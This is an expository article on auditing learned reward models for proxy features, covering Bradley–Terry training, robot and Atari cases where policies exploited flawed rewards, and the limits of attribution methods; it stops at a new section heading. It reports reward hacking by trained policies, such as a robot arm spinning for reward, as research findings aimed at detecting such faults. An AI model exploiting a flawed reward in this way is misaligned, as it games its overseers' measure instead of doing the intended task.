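# Auditing Learned Reward Models for Proxy Objectives: Feature Attribution, TCAV and Their Limits

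## What a reward model learns and why test accuracy does not settle it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response, or a state of some environment, and returns one number for how good the response or state is. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person picks the better of two responses. They then train another AI system, the policy, to earn high scores from the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models also have smaller uses, such as filtering training data and best-of-N selection, where a developer draws N responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score.

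Developers train reward models on human comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. The resulting network may score something other than what those people wanted. For example, if longer answers won most of the comparisons because they contained more information, the network may have learned to reward length. Length would then be a proxy, a feature the reward model scores in place of what people wanted because the two were correlated in the training data. A policy trained on that score will write long answers whether or not they contain more information.

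Auditing a reward model means finding out which features affect its score and whether they are the right ones. Developers usually cite a reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons as evidence that it is sound, but this evidence is much weaker than it looks.

### Learning a score from comparisons

The usual recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical account of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it as follows. Each item *i* has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and a judge picks *i* over *j* with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any real number, and the probability depends on the difference in scores alone. For a prompt *x* and two responses:

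$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of 2 points gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $y^+$ is the response the person chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected, the loss on that pair is

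$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

A pair that the network ranks correctly by 2 points has a loss of 0.13, and the same pair ranked wrongly by 2 points has a loss of 2.13. The loss has no term for helpfulness or truth, so any feature that separates chosen from rejected responses, for whatever reason, will lower it.

The network itself is usually a language model with a new last layer. A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, keeps a vector of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) and updates it layer by layer. The reward model takes the vector at the last token after the last layer, called the final hidden state *h*, and passes it through one linear layer, the reward head:

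$$r(x,y) = w_r \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

The weight vector $w_r$ has as many entries as the hidden state *h*. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, one of two open reward models that *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) analyzes, *h* comes after the last of 32 layers and has 4,096 entries. For two responses to the same prompt, the constant *b* cancels, so their scores differ by $w_r \cdot (h_1 - h_2)$. A difference that a rater sees between the responses affects the score only to the extent that it moves the hidden state along $w_r$.

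Some reward models are built differently. ArmoRM, the other model Nadaf studied, has a head with 19 outputs, one per objective, and a mixing rule that depends on the prompt, so it has no single $w_r$. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to rate a response. Its score is the rating it writes, and it has no reward head. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) obtained scores from two closed judges by averaging ten sampled rating digits.

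### The shift that comparisons cannot fix

Adding any function *c* of the prompt alone to the score gives a new reward, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Both responses to a prompt shift by the same amount, so the difference between their scores does not change. The Bradley–Terry probabilities, the loss, the test accuracy and every best-of-N choice are identical under *r* and *r'*. Comparisons therefore determine a reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt, and only score differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful. Scores of 7 for an answer to a medical question and 3 for a poem do not show that the medical answer was better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also warns against reading the raw score as an absolute utility.

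Reward models can score on very different scales. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. The average score over the tokens that the models share was −30.4 for one model and 16.6 for another. The variance was about 12 for one Skywork model and below 0.001 for ArmoRM, so a gap of 0.1 is negligible on the Skywork model's scale but more than three standard deviations on ArmoRM's. Anyone who compares the size of a bias across models has to express it relative to the spread of each model's scores.

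The policy ignores the shift too, at least under the standard training objective. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, start from the known solution for a policy that maximises reward while paying a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Adding $c(x)$ multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities for that prompt are normalized, so the policy doesn't change. But doubling *r* has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that order every pair the same way, and therefore have the same ranking accuracy, can still produce different policies.

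The shift $c(x)$ does matter when a developer filters a dataset by keeping the highest-scoring responses across many prompts, because it can then determine which prompts remain. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six reward models and subtracted from each score the model's average on reference responses to the same prompt. This left every within-prompt ranking unchanged, but the top 30 percent of a pool of rated responses became worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a 0-to-4 helpfulness scale. So the level of the score carried some information about quality, although half of the models were trained on pairwise preferences with a loss that does nothing to make the level informative. An audit that compares responses to one prompt at a time cannot detect this component. That is acceptable if the reward model will be used to train a policy, but it is a gap if the model will be used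 to filter data.

### Causal features, spurious features and the case of length

The standard illustration of a proxy is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A network learns to drive by copying a human from camera images that show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives the car itself, the light stays off until it brakes, so it fails to brake when it should. An identical network that never sees the dashboard has to decide when to brake by looking for things like a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

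The pedestrian is a causal feature because the true judgement depends on it, while the brake light is a spurious feature because it only correlates with that judgement. For reward models, the true judgement is the rater's true preference rather than the driver's decision.

Held-out data from the same driver would not expose the fault, because the light and the braking occur together there too. De Haan and colleagues reproduce figures from an earlier driving study that compared a network given the car's recent path with one that was not. The network with the extra history predicted held-out driving better (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it drove the car, it covered little more than half the distance and collided almost twice as often (6.49 times against 3.38). An intervention, such as switching the light on by hand to see whether the driver brakes, does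 separate cause from correlate. The equivalent in text is a matched pair, two responses that differ as nearly as possible in only one feature.

Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward does not change with it when the prompt and all the other listed features are held fixed. This definition applies only where responses can differ in that feature alone, which is not always possible in language. For example, a two-word answer has no version with forty exclamation marks. They also stress that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features are causal, so an auditor needs something else, such as an intervention or a trusted label.

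Length is hard to separate from quality. A fuller answer is often better, but it is also often more hedged or more flattering, so length can be related to quality both directly and through other traits. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated outputs of deliberately different quality, and the longer output was the better one in 99.3 percent of the human comparisons. The human judges picked the better output only 66.9 percent of the time, so always choosing the longer one would have been more accurate. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) present a method for removing length bias, but they leave open whether human preference is independent of length and note that users sometimes explicitly ask for long answers.

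Zero correlation with length is therefore the wrong target. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) use a narrower target, which is that with correctness held fixed, verbosity alone should not make a reward model favour a wrong answer. They wrote short and long correct solutions to the same school maths problems and checked how often each beat an incorrect solution. An older reward model favoured the long versions. Several recent models, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, scored the long versions lower, so concise wrong answers could beat verbose correct ones. Both are length biases, and a correlation computed over mixed responses could not separate either from a preference justified by differences in quality.

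### Three robot tasks

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the founding demonstration that a reward model can pass its test and still be badly wrong. It uses simulated robot tasks where the true reward is a known formula, so the learned reward can be checked against it, which is not possible for essays or advice. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

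For each task, the team trained an expert policy on the true reward, then made it act at random some fraction of the time, from never to always. This gave 324 runs of varying quality. They compared every pair of runs, 52,326 in all, and used the true reward to label the better run in each. They then trained a small network to predict reward from these labels and measured its accuracy on 1,770 comparisons among 60 new runs. Finally, they trained a new policy on the learned reward for a million steps, with three random seeds per task, and as a control trained a policy in the same way on the true reward.

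| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy of the learned reward | 0.966 | 0.976 | 0.928 |
| Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| Success rate, policy trained on true reward | 0.827 | 0.990 | 0.970 |
| Learned reward's score for its own policy | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the policy trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

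A policy can fail because reinforcement learning went badly, even when the reward model is sound. The last two rows rule out that explanation here. The learned reward scored the failing policy above the successful one in all three tasks, so the policies were doing what it rewarded. By contrast, on a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, with the full set of comparisons, the learned reward scored the good policy well above the bad one (816 against 191), and the researchers attributed the poor result to the reinforcement learning.

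In Reacher, the robot folded its arm and spun. The learned reward ranked folded arms below successful reaches in the test data and was 96.6 percent accurate on such varied pairs. But it scored fast spinning far higher than either, and none of the comparisons included a robot spinning that fast.

The feeding failure can be explained in one dimension. Let *d* be the spoon's position minus the mouth's, so that *d* is negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind the head. The true reward contains a distance term like $-|d|$, which peaks at the mouth. In front of the face, $-|d|$ equals *d*. Almost all the recorded runs approached from the front, so the comparisons contained little information to distinguish "get closer" from "increase *d*". The network learned to reward an increase in *d*, so its score kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth and moved behind the person's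 head.

The feature at fault here is causal. The true reward does depend on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the network learned the wrong function of that distance. When Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that did not affect the true reward, Reacher improved drastically, but Feeding did not. An auditor who only checks a list of suspicious irrelevant features would miss this kind of error.

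### What the gradient maps showed

The team used gradient saliency maps, a technique from Michaud, Gleave and Russell, to explain the failures. They ran the trained policy once, fed the run through the reward network, and computed how much a slight increase in each input would change the reward at each time step. In Feeding, the gradient on the signed distance was positive and nearly constant, whereas a correct reward's gradient would turn negative as soon as the spoon passed the mouth. In Itch Scratching, the gradients were strongly positive on two components of the distance to the target and on the last two joints of the arm, which fits the flailing motion the robot learned.

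Reacher's map is the most instructive for an auditor. The gradient on the arm's angular velocity was positive but small, and it came from a slight excess of fast, high-reward states in the training data. It gave the policy most of its reward only because velocity could grow so large. The researchers saw this by plotting each input's range during the run next to the gradients.

All these maps came from runs of policies already trained on the learned reward, and the researchers knew by then that the policies failed. The maps explain those failures well, but the study did not test whether someone with only the reward network and its training data would have picked out the faint velocity gradient in advance. There is some reason to doubt it, since most of the input range that made the gradient matter did not exist before the policies were trained.

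### Why accuracy misses it

Test comparisons come from the same source as training comparisons, so a proxy that predicts preferences in training also predicts them in testing. Optimisation then moves the policy to states where the proxy fails. Tien and colleagues measured this with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions over a chosen set of states. In the Feeding task, a reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than one learned from clean labels on the states in the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it on the states that reinforcement learning visited (0.164 against 0.130). Enlarging the reward network produced the same reversal. In the experiments with label noise, reward models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse behaviour than models with an accuracy of 0.985 that were trained on less data.

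Hiding the food's position from the reward model did similar damage. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spill the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97.3 to 4.0 percent. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99 percent of the time, so the task was still learnable.

The researchers chose tasks that exhibit the problem, so their results don't show how common it is. They also used tiny networks, synthetic labels, and inputs that were lists of physical quantities instead of text. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) uses gridworld tasks in which an agent carries a glass of water that ripples while it moves. In runs that go straight to the goal and stop, still water predicts success, although the agent could still the water by stopping anywhere. With standard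 preference learning in a version with lava, the average return over five random seeds was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, and Chen and colleagues attribute differences of this sort to how often a seed ended up rewarding the still water. Networks trained by the same procedure can therefore learn different rewards, so an audit result for one does not carry over to the next.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) describes a language reward model trained on a widely used public preference dataset in which surface cues predict the chosen response, so exploiting them is the correct solution to the training problem as posed. *SteerRM* (2026) cites the benchmark RM-Bench, on which many reward models fall to nearly random accuracy when the test pairs control for style. Fein and colleagues found biases towards length, confident wording and agreement with the user in reward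 models that included the one then at the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

### The order of an audit

Since accuracy cannot do the job, an audit has to go looking for particular proxies. The steps build on each other:

1. Propose candidate proxies. Length, confident tone, formatting and flattery are the usual ones in text. The Feeding result is a reason to add features that do matter but that the network may have learned in the wrong shape, for example "more detail is always better".
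2. Test the candidates on text. Rewrite responses into matched pairs and record the change in score within one prompt, where the prompt-only shift cancels.
3. Look inside the network. Trace the score to parts of the input, split it up at the reward head, and check whether a direction in the activations that stands for the proxy pushes the score up.
4. Repair what the tests confirmed, by changing the training data or removing the proxy from the hidden state, and run the tests from step 2 again along with a general accuracy check.
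5. Limit the conclusion to responses like the ones in the audit, because a policy trained on the reward may produce very different ones, as the spinning Reacher arm did.

An auditor needs access to the weights to compute gradients, read activations or make repairs inside the network, but needs only scores for the other steps. For an LLM judge without a scalar head, the auditor can run only the input-side tests.

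Testing a reward model on text comes before examining its internals because a network with thousands of directions in its hidden state will always contain some that line up with length or confidence, and an auditor can't tell which of them matter without measuring a change in score. Fein and colleagues worked in roughly this order. They measured each bias on controlled text, located a direction for it in the final hidden state, projected that direction out, and then measured the bias and overall accuracy again. This worked for length, expressed uncertainty and answer position, but flattery and the writing styles of particular language models remained known faults with no easy fix.

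## Tracing the score to parts of the input

Feature attribution divides a model's output among its inputs. For a reward model, it assigns each word of a response, or each pixel of a game screen, a number for its contribution to the score. People usually display these numbers as a coloured overlay on the input, called a saliency map. Unlike rewriting tests, which can only check features that someone has already named, a saliency map can point to a proxy that nobody had thought to test.

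The common methods give different numbers for the same response, and the numbers support fewer conclusions than they appear to. An invented reward with two inputs, length *L* and correctness *C*, is enough to show both problems:

$$r = 0.8L + 1.0C + 0.5LC$$

Because of the last term, correctness adds more to the score in a longer answer. The response under study has *L* = 1 and *C* = 1, so it scores 2.3. The auditor wants to know how much of the score came from length.

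### Four methods

The raw gradient is the partial derivative of the score with respect to each input, $\partial r/\partial x_i$. For length it is 0.8 + 0.5*C* = 1.3, and for correctness it is 1.0 + 0.5*L* = 1.5. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every input. It describes exactly how the score responds to very small changes, but not to larger ones. Suppose a reward model's score climbs with length up to 300 words and then stays flat. At 500 words the gradient for length is zero, although length contributed much of the score. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer language models, lists this problem, called saturation, and instability as the weaknesses of plain gradients. A variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, which reduces the noise but still describes the score only near the response.

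Occlusion removes or blurs one part of the input and measures how far the score falls. Without length the example scores 1.0, a fall of 1.3, and without correctness it scores 0.8, a fall of 1.5. These falls are measured directly on the model, and the auditor needs only its scores. But they add up to 2.8, more than the whole score, because each removal also removes the interaction term. Redundant inputs cause the opposite error. If a response contains two confident phrases and either is enough to earn the points, removing one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant.

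Integrated gradients starts from a baseline *b*, an input that stands for the absence of everything, and moves in a straight line to the real input, averaging the gradient on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

With baseline (0,0), both inputs equal α at each point on the line. The gradient for length there is 0.8 + 0.5α, which averages 1.05, and the gradient for correctness is 1.0 + 0.5α, which averages 1.25. These averages sum to 2.3, which equals the difference in score between the response and the baseline. This property is called completeness. Saturation is less of a problem here because the line also crosses the region where the score was still rising.

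Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are the *N* inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the inputs in the set *S* are present:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value of input *i* is what it contributes when the inputs are added one at a time, averaged over every possible order. Length adds 0.8 if it comes first and 1.3 if it comes second, so its value is 1.05. Correctness adds 1.0 or 1.5, so its value is 1.25. Shapley values are also complete, give equal shares to inputs that contribute equally, and give nothing to an input that never changes the score. However, the formula needs a score for each of the $2^N$ subsets, which is more than a million for a text of 20 units. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups words into phrases or sentences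 and treats distant groups as single blocks, so the number of scores grows with the square of *N* instead.

| Method | Length | Correctness | Sum | Cost for *N* inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 1.30 | 1.50 | no meaning | one forward and one backward pass |
| Occlusion | 1.30 | 1.50 | 2.80 | *N* + 1 scores |
| Integrated gradients | 1.05 | 1.25 | 2.30 | one gradient per point on the line |
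| Shapley values | 1.05 | 1.25 | 2.30 | $2^N$ scores if exact |

The agreement in the last two rows is weak evidence that 1.05 is right. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods that satisfy the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions, so two of them will often agree whatever the model does.

### How the baseline changes the answer

The values 1.05 and 1.25 hold only relative to an empty answer. An auditor could just as reasonably ask why this response scored differently from some other response, and use that one as the baseline. Integrated gradients then gives:

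| Baseline (*L*, *C*) | Baseline score | Length | Correctness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty answer (0, 0) | 0 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| Short correct answer (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Equally long wrong answer (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Longer wrong answer (2, 0) | 1.6 | −1.05 | 1.75 | 0.70 |

Every row uses the same reward function and the same response. In the last row, length gets −1.05 because the response is shorter than its rival, which lowers its score. The score still rises with length, and the gradient at the response is still 1.3, so the −1.05 does not mean that the model penalises long answers.

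Text has no natural zero, so an auditor has to choose what an absent word looks like. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, measured how much this matters. They worked with process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and defined a token's attribution as the fall in score when a "null" token takes its place. Instead of rescoring the text once per token, they approximated the fall from a single gradient:

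$$\mathcal{I}_i \approx \nabla_{e_i} r \cdot (e_i - e_\varnothing)$$

where $e_i$ is the token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the network's input, and $e_\varnothing$ is the null token's. They used the attributions to decide which tokens should get most of the reward while training a maths model, and then measured the model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks. With the padding token as the null, accuracy was 53.8 percent. The average of all token embeddings gave 52.5, a vector of zeros 51.4, and the token that ends a turn of conversation 50.3. Giving every token in a step the same reward, with no attribution at all, gave 50.6, so the worst null token made attribution slightly worse than useless. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that an end-of-turn token signals a finished answer, which is part of what the reward model judges, so inserting it adds evidence instead of removing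 it.

### Attribute the difference between two responses

The shift *c*(*x*), which depends only on the prompt, affects attribution directly. If an auditor attributes a single score to all the words in the input, with a baseline that blanks out the prompt as well, the attributions have to account for *c*(*x*) too, and the words of the prompt receive credit for a quantity that training never pinned down. The difference

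$$d = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

does not contain *c*(*x*). An attribution of *d* to a word in the prompt describes how that word affects the preference for $y_1$ over $y_2$, which is what the training loss acted on. For words in the responses the shift does no harm as long as the prompt stays fixed, but the question is still comparative, and the rival response is the natural reference.

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) perturbs both responses of a pair and sorts the perturbations by whether they reverse the model's preference. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) also explain pairs, but in sentences instead of numbers. They then edit the responses to check whether the score moves as the explanation predicts. GPT-4o's explanations of three reward models' preferences passed this check in both directions only 35 to 38 percent of the time.

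Responses of different lengths need extra care. Suppose $y_1$ has 300 tokens and $y_2$ has 100, and the baseline for each is a row of padding tokens of the same length. By completeness, the token attributions for $y_1$ minus those for $y_2$ add up to

$$\big[r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big] - \big[r(b_{300}) - r(b_{100})\big]$$

If the model rewards length itself, some of that effect falls in the second bracket and isn't credited to any token. For a reward model that only counts tokens, every attribution is zero, because replacing a token with padding leaves the count unchanged. An auditor looking for a length proxy should therefore delete text instead of replacing it with padding, or at least report the scores of both baselines.

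### Saliency maps of learned rewards

To their knowledge, Michaud, Gleave and Russell were the first to apply neural network interpretability methods to reward functions, in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). They trained reward networks to predict the true reward directly, on transitions recorded from an expert policy. The networks learned the wrong rule, even though this task is easier than learning from human comparisons.

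In their simplest environment, an agent moves on an 11 × 11 grid towards a goal block, which appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The network receives the images before and after a move. The true reward is 1 when the agent lands on the goal and 0 otherwise. Computing it takes both images, because the agent covers the goal when it lands there and only the earlier image shows where the goal was. But the gradient was large on the pixels of the later image and small on those of the earlier one. The researchers guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal is visible anywhere in the later image and 1 if not. This shortcut was always right in the training data, because the goal disappeared only when the agent reached it.

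They tested the guess with transitions they made by hand. With the goal deleted from the grid, the network output a value close to 1, as if the agent had succeeded. With goals in both corners and the agent arriving at one of them, it output a value close to 0, although the correct value was 1. With many goals on the grid, the output was negative. The gradient map had shown only which image mattered. The negative output refined the guess by showing that the network subtracted reward for visible goals instead of adding reward for their absence.

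For Atari games, where the relevant objects cover blocks of pixels, the team used occlusion, blurring one region of the screen at a time. In Breakout the reward network depended mostly on the ball, as it should. In Seaquest it depended mostly on the score display, which changes when the player earns points, so the network could predict reward from those pixels without learning anything about the game. The display in Breakout updates one step too late to be useful for this. Removing the display made the Seaquest network's output much noisier but did not change the Breakout network's output.

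They then trained policies on the true reward and on the learned reward, with and without the display on screen. All the reward networks had been trained with the display visible.

| Game | Return, true reward | Return, learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, display shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, display removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, display shown | 1746.0 | 712.0 | 41% |
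| Seaquest, display removed | 934.0 | 540.0 | 58% |

With the display removed, the Seaquest network still trained a policy that earned 540 points, compared with 712 with the display, even though the display was the input it depended on most. The Breakout network's map showed nothing wrong, but that network did no better relative to the true reward. These are single figures with no measure of spread, so small gaps mean little, but the maps clearly did not predict which reward would train the worse policy.

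The gridworld gave the same result. In a version with goals in both corners, the learned reward's outputs were badly off, about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Policies trained on it still did almost exactly as well as those trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal scored higher than not reaching one. The flaw would matter in a different world, such as one with an object that deletes all the goals when the agent touches it, because an agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object.

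Michaud and colleagues point out that saliency maps give equal weight to all changes in a reward model's output, although some changes affect the policy more than others. Multiplying every reward by a large constant changes every output but not the best policy, provided training includes no penalty for drifting from a reference model. Swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states may barely change the outputs but completely change the policy. In Tien and colleagues' robot tasks, though, the features that the maps highlighted did ruin the policies.

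The rule from this work was to use saliency maps to form hypotheses and hand-made inputs to test them. Michaud and colleagues also warn that their methods could give auditors a false sense of security, because a map may not reveal a problem.

### Token scores from language reward models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 attribute a language reward model's score to individual tokens or phrases in order to train policies faster, since a single reward at the end of a response doesn't show which words earned it. Cao and colleagues used Shapley values, with *v*(*S*) as the reward model's score for a partial text in which blank spaces replace the missing parts. In one of their examples, a film review scored for positive sentiment, "moving" received +4.0 and "powerful" +2.2, while most of the phrase "disturbing to sit through" received negative credit. An older method that divides the reward according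 to the model's attention weights gave significant credit to the final full stop and almost none to the words that mattered.

Policies trained on these Shapley credits reached an average reward of 9.27 on film reviews, 4.35 on summaries and 7.31 on following instructions. Policies that received the reward only at the end reached 6.86, 1.60 and 6.93, in the same order. Spreading the reward evenly over all tokens gave 7.73, 1.68 and 6.17, so some of the gain on reviews did not require attribution.

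Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*, had less success with raw attributions. They compared Shapley estimates with LIME, which masks random words, scores the results, and fits a small linear model to the scores. On a dataset of helpful dialogue, policies trained on Shapley estimates reached an average reward of 5.91 and those trained on LIME 5.86, against 5.94 with no token scores. On a second dataset, both reached 4.46, against 4.35 with no token scores. They then treated the attributions as noisy estimates and searched for the best way to weight them. A weighted mix of the two reached 6.58 on the first dataset and 4.51 on the second.

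Attribution also works on an LLM judge if the auditor has its weights. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes the gradient of the log-probability of the judge's verdict, "True" or "False" on some criterion, and multiplies it by each token's embedding. This amounts to one-step integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros, the baseline that came third of four in the null-token comparison. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the policy, training with the token scores gave 68.9 on a benchmark of research questions, compared with 65.9 for ordinary training.

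These results show that the attributions carry some information about the reward, but most of these methods discard the sign of each attribution. Zhang and colleagues and Koo and colleagues pass the token scores through a softmax, which turns them all into positive shares. Wu and colleagues use only the size of each attribution, because keeping the sign lowered accuracy from 53.8 to 52.6 percent. Training may not require the sign, but an auditor needs it to tell whether confident wording raises or lowers the score. None of the four studies set out to find a proxy, so their gains don't show that token attribution would expose one. Experiments with deliberately planted proxies test that directly.

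### Does the map depend on the model?

Maps can look convincing for reasons unrelated to the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the maps before and after. The second trains the same architecture on data with shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps stay the same in either test, they cannot be explaining what the network learned.

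On image classifiers, plain gradients passed the weight-randomization test. Guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed even when every weight was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Integrated gradients and gradient-times-input gave mixed results. The rank correlation between the signed maps from the original and randomized networks fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the shape of the bird in the photograph was still visible. Both methods multiply by the input, so the input's structure shows through whatever the network does. People who judged these maps by eye could mistake the output of a randomized network for an explanation.

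*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) again found that the rank correlation for integrated gradients drops close to zero once the last layer is random. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of these tests depends on the task. Guided backpropagation produced accurate maps and passed when images contained several objects but only one determined the label. The tests are therefore better for ruling out a method for a particular task than for ranking methods in general.

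On a reward model, a version of the first test takes little compute. The auditor replaces the reward head $w_r$ with a random vector, recomputes the map, and compares its signed values with those of the original. If the map does not change, it must come from the text or the underlying language model rather than the reward. Attention maps always fail this test because the network computes attention weights before it reaches the reward head, so replacing the head cannot change them.

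### The impossibility results

An attribution method can pass every sanity check and still not support the conclusion an auditor wants to draw. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for complete and linear methods, which include integrated gradients and SHAP, the standard software version of Shapley values. A method is linear here if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

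Suppose an auditor wants to decide from an attribution whether the score near some response rises with length or ignores it. Let specificity be the chance of correctly concluding that the score ignores length, and sensitivity the chance of correctly concluding that it rises, each for the worst case among the models that fit the description. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both. The theorem states that for any rule based on a complete and linear attribution,

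$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so no rule can beat the coin. It requires only that the class of models be rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks are, and that the baseline lie outside the neighbourhood in question.

With one input, completeness forces the attribution to equal the score at the response minus the score at the baseline, however the function behaves near the response. Suppose the score falls from 2.0 at 100 words to 1.0 at 400, then rises to 1.2 at 500. With the 100-word answer as baseline, the 500-word answer gets a length attribution of −0.8, although adding words would raise its score. Changing the function far from the response can therefore produce any attribution while leaving the behaviour nearby the same.

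This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues checked by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image, and comparing the attributions with what happened when they varied each feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on tables, but no method beat guessing on images. None of these networks was a reward model. Performance also depends on the task, since *GrAInS* found integrated gradients the most reliable method in its tests on language models. Michaud and colleagues found that integrated gradients and Shapley values both performed poorly on their reward networks.

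*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), whose proof was verified in the proof-checking language Lean, shows that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are collinear, meaning that they rise and fall together. This limits claims such as "length is the second most important feature". The core argument assumes only that equally good models can rely on the features differently, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change from one to the next. Length and informativeness go together in most preference data, so faithful rankings for two equally accurate reward models may put these two features in opposite orders.

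### Uses that survive

All these theorems limit what an auditor can infer from the attribution alone. They do not touch the practice of treating a map as a list of places to look, then changing the input and scoring it again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend exactly this kind of repeated querying and calculate what it costs. If the score changes by at most *K* per unit of a feature, and the auditor wants to detect a change of at least ε somewhere within a range δ, then *n* evaluations at random points give perfect specificity and a sensitivity of

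$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{K\delta}\right)^n$$

With *K* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five evaluations give 92 percent. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and ten features need roughly 20,000 for the same precision. It therefore makes sense to use a map to shorten the list of features first, though a zero on the map doesn't prove that a feature is harmless.

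Some interpretations of an attribution are also exact, within a limited scope. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the plain gradient reliably shows whether the score responds to a sufficiently small change. This guarantee does not cover text edits, because replacing one word with another is too large a jump between embeddings. Occlusion correctly measures the effect of the particular deletion. For a linear function, all the usual methods recover the model's behaviour. The reward head is linear, so the score can be split exactly at that point in the network, but Nadaf found on two reward models that this kind of linear attribution did not predict which internal components mattered causally.

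When there are few enough possible inputs, an auditor can skip attribution and score them all. Christian and colleagues did this with one-token answers, scoring about 128,000 for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. They found that the models overvalue common tokens and give low scores to words for some groups of people, including "Black people" and "Jews", possibly as a side effect of training for harmlessness. There are too many longer answers to score them all, so the team searched them with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which uses the gradient to pick promising token swaps, scores each resulting text with the reward model, and keeps the swap that scores best.

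## Rewriting responses to test what moves the score

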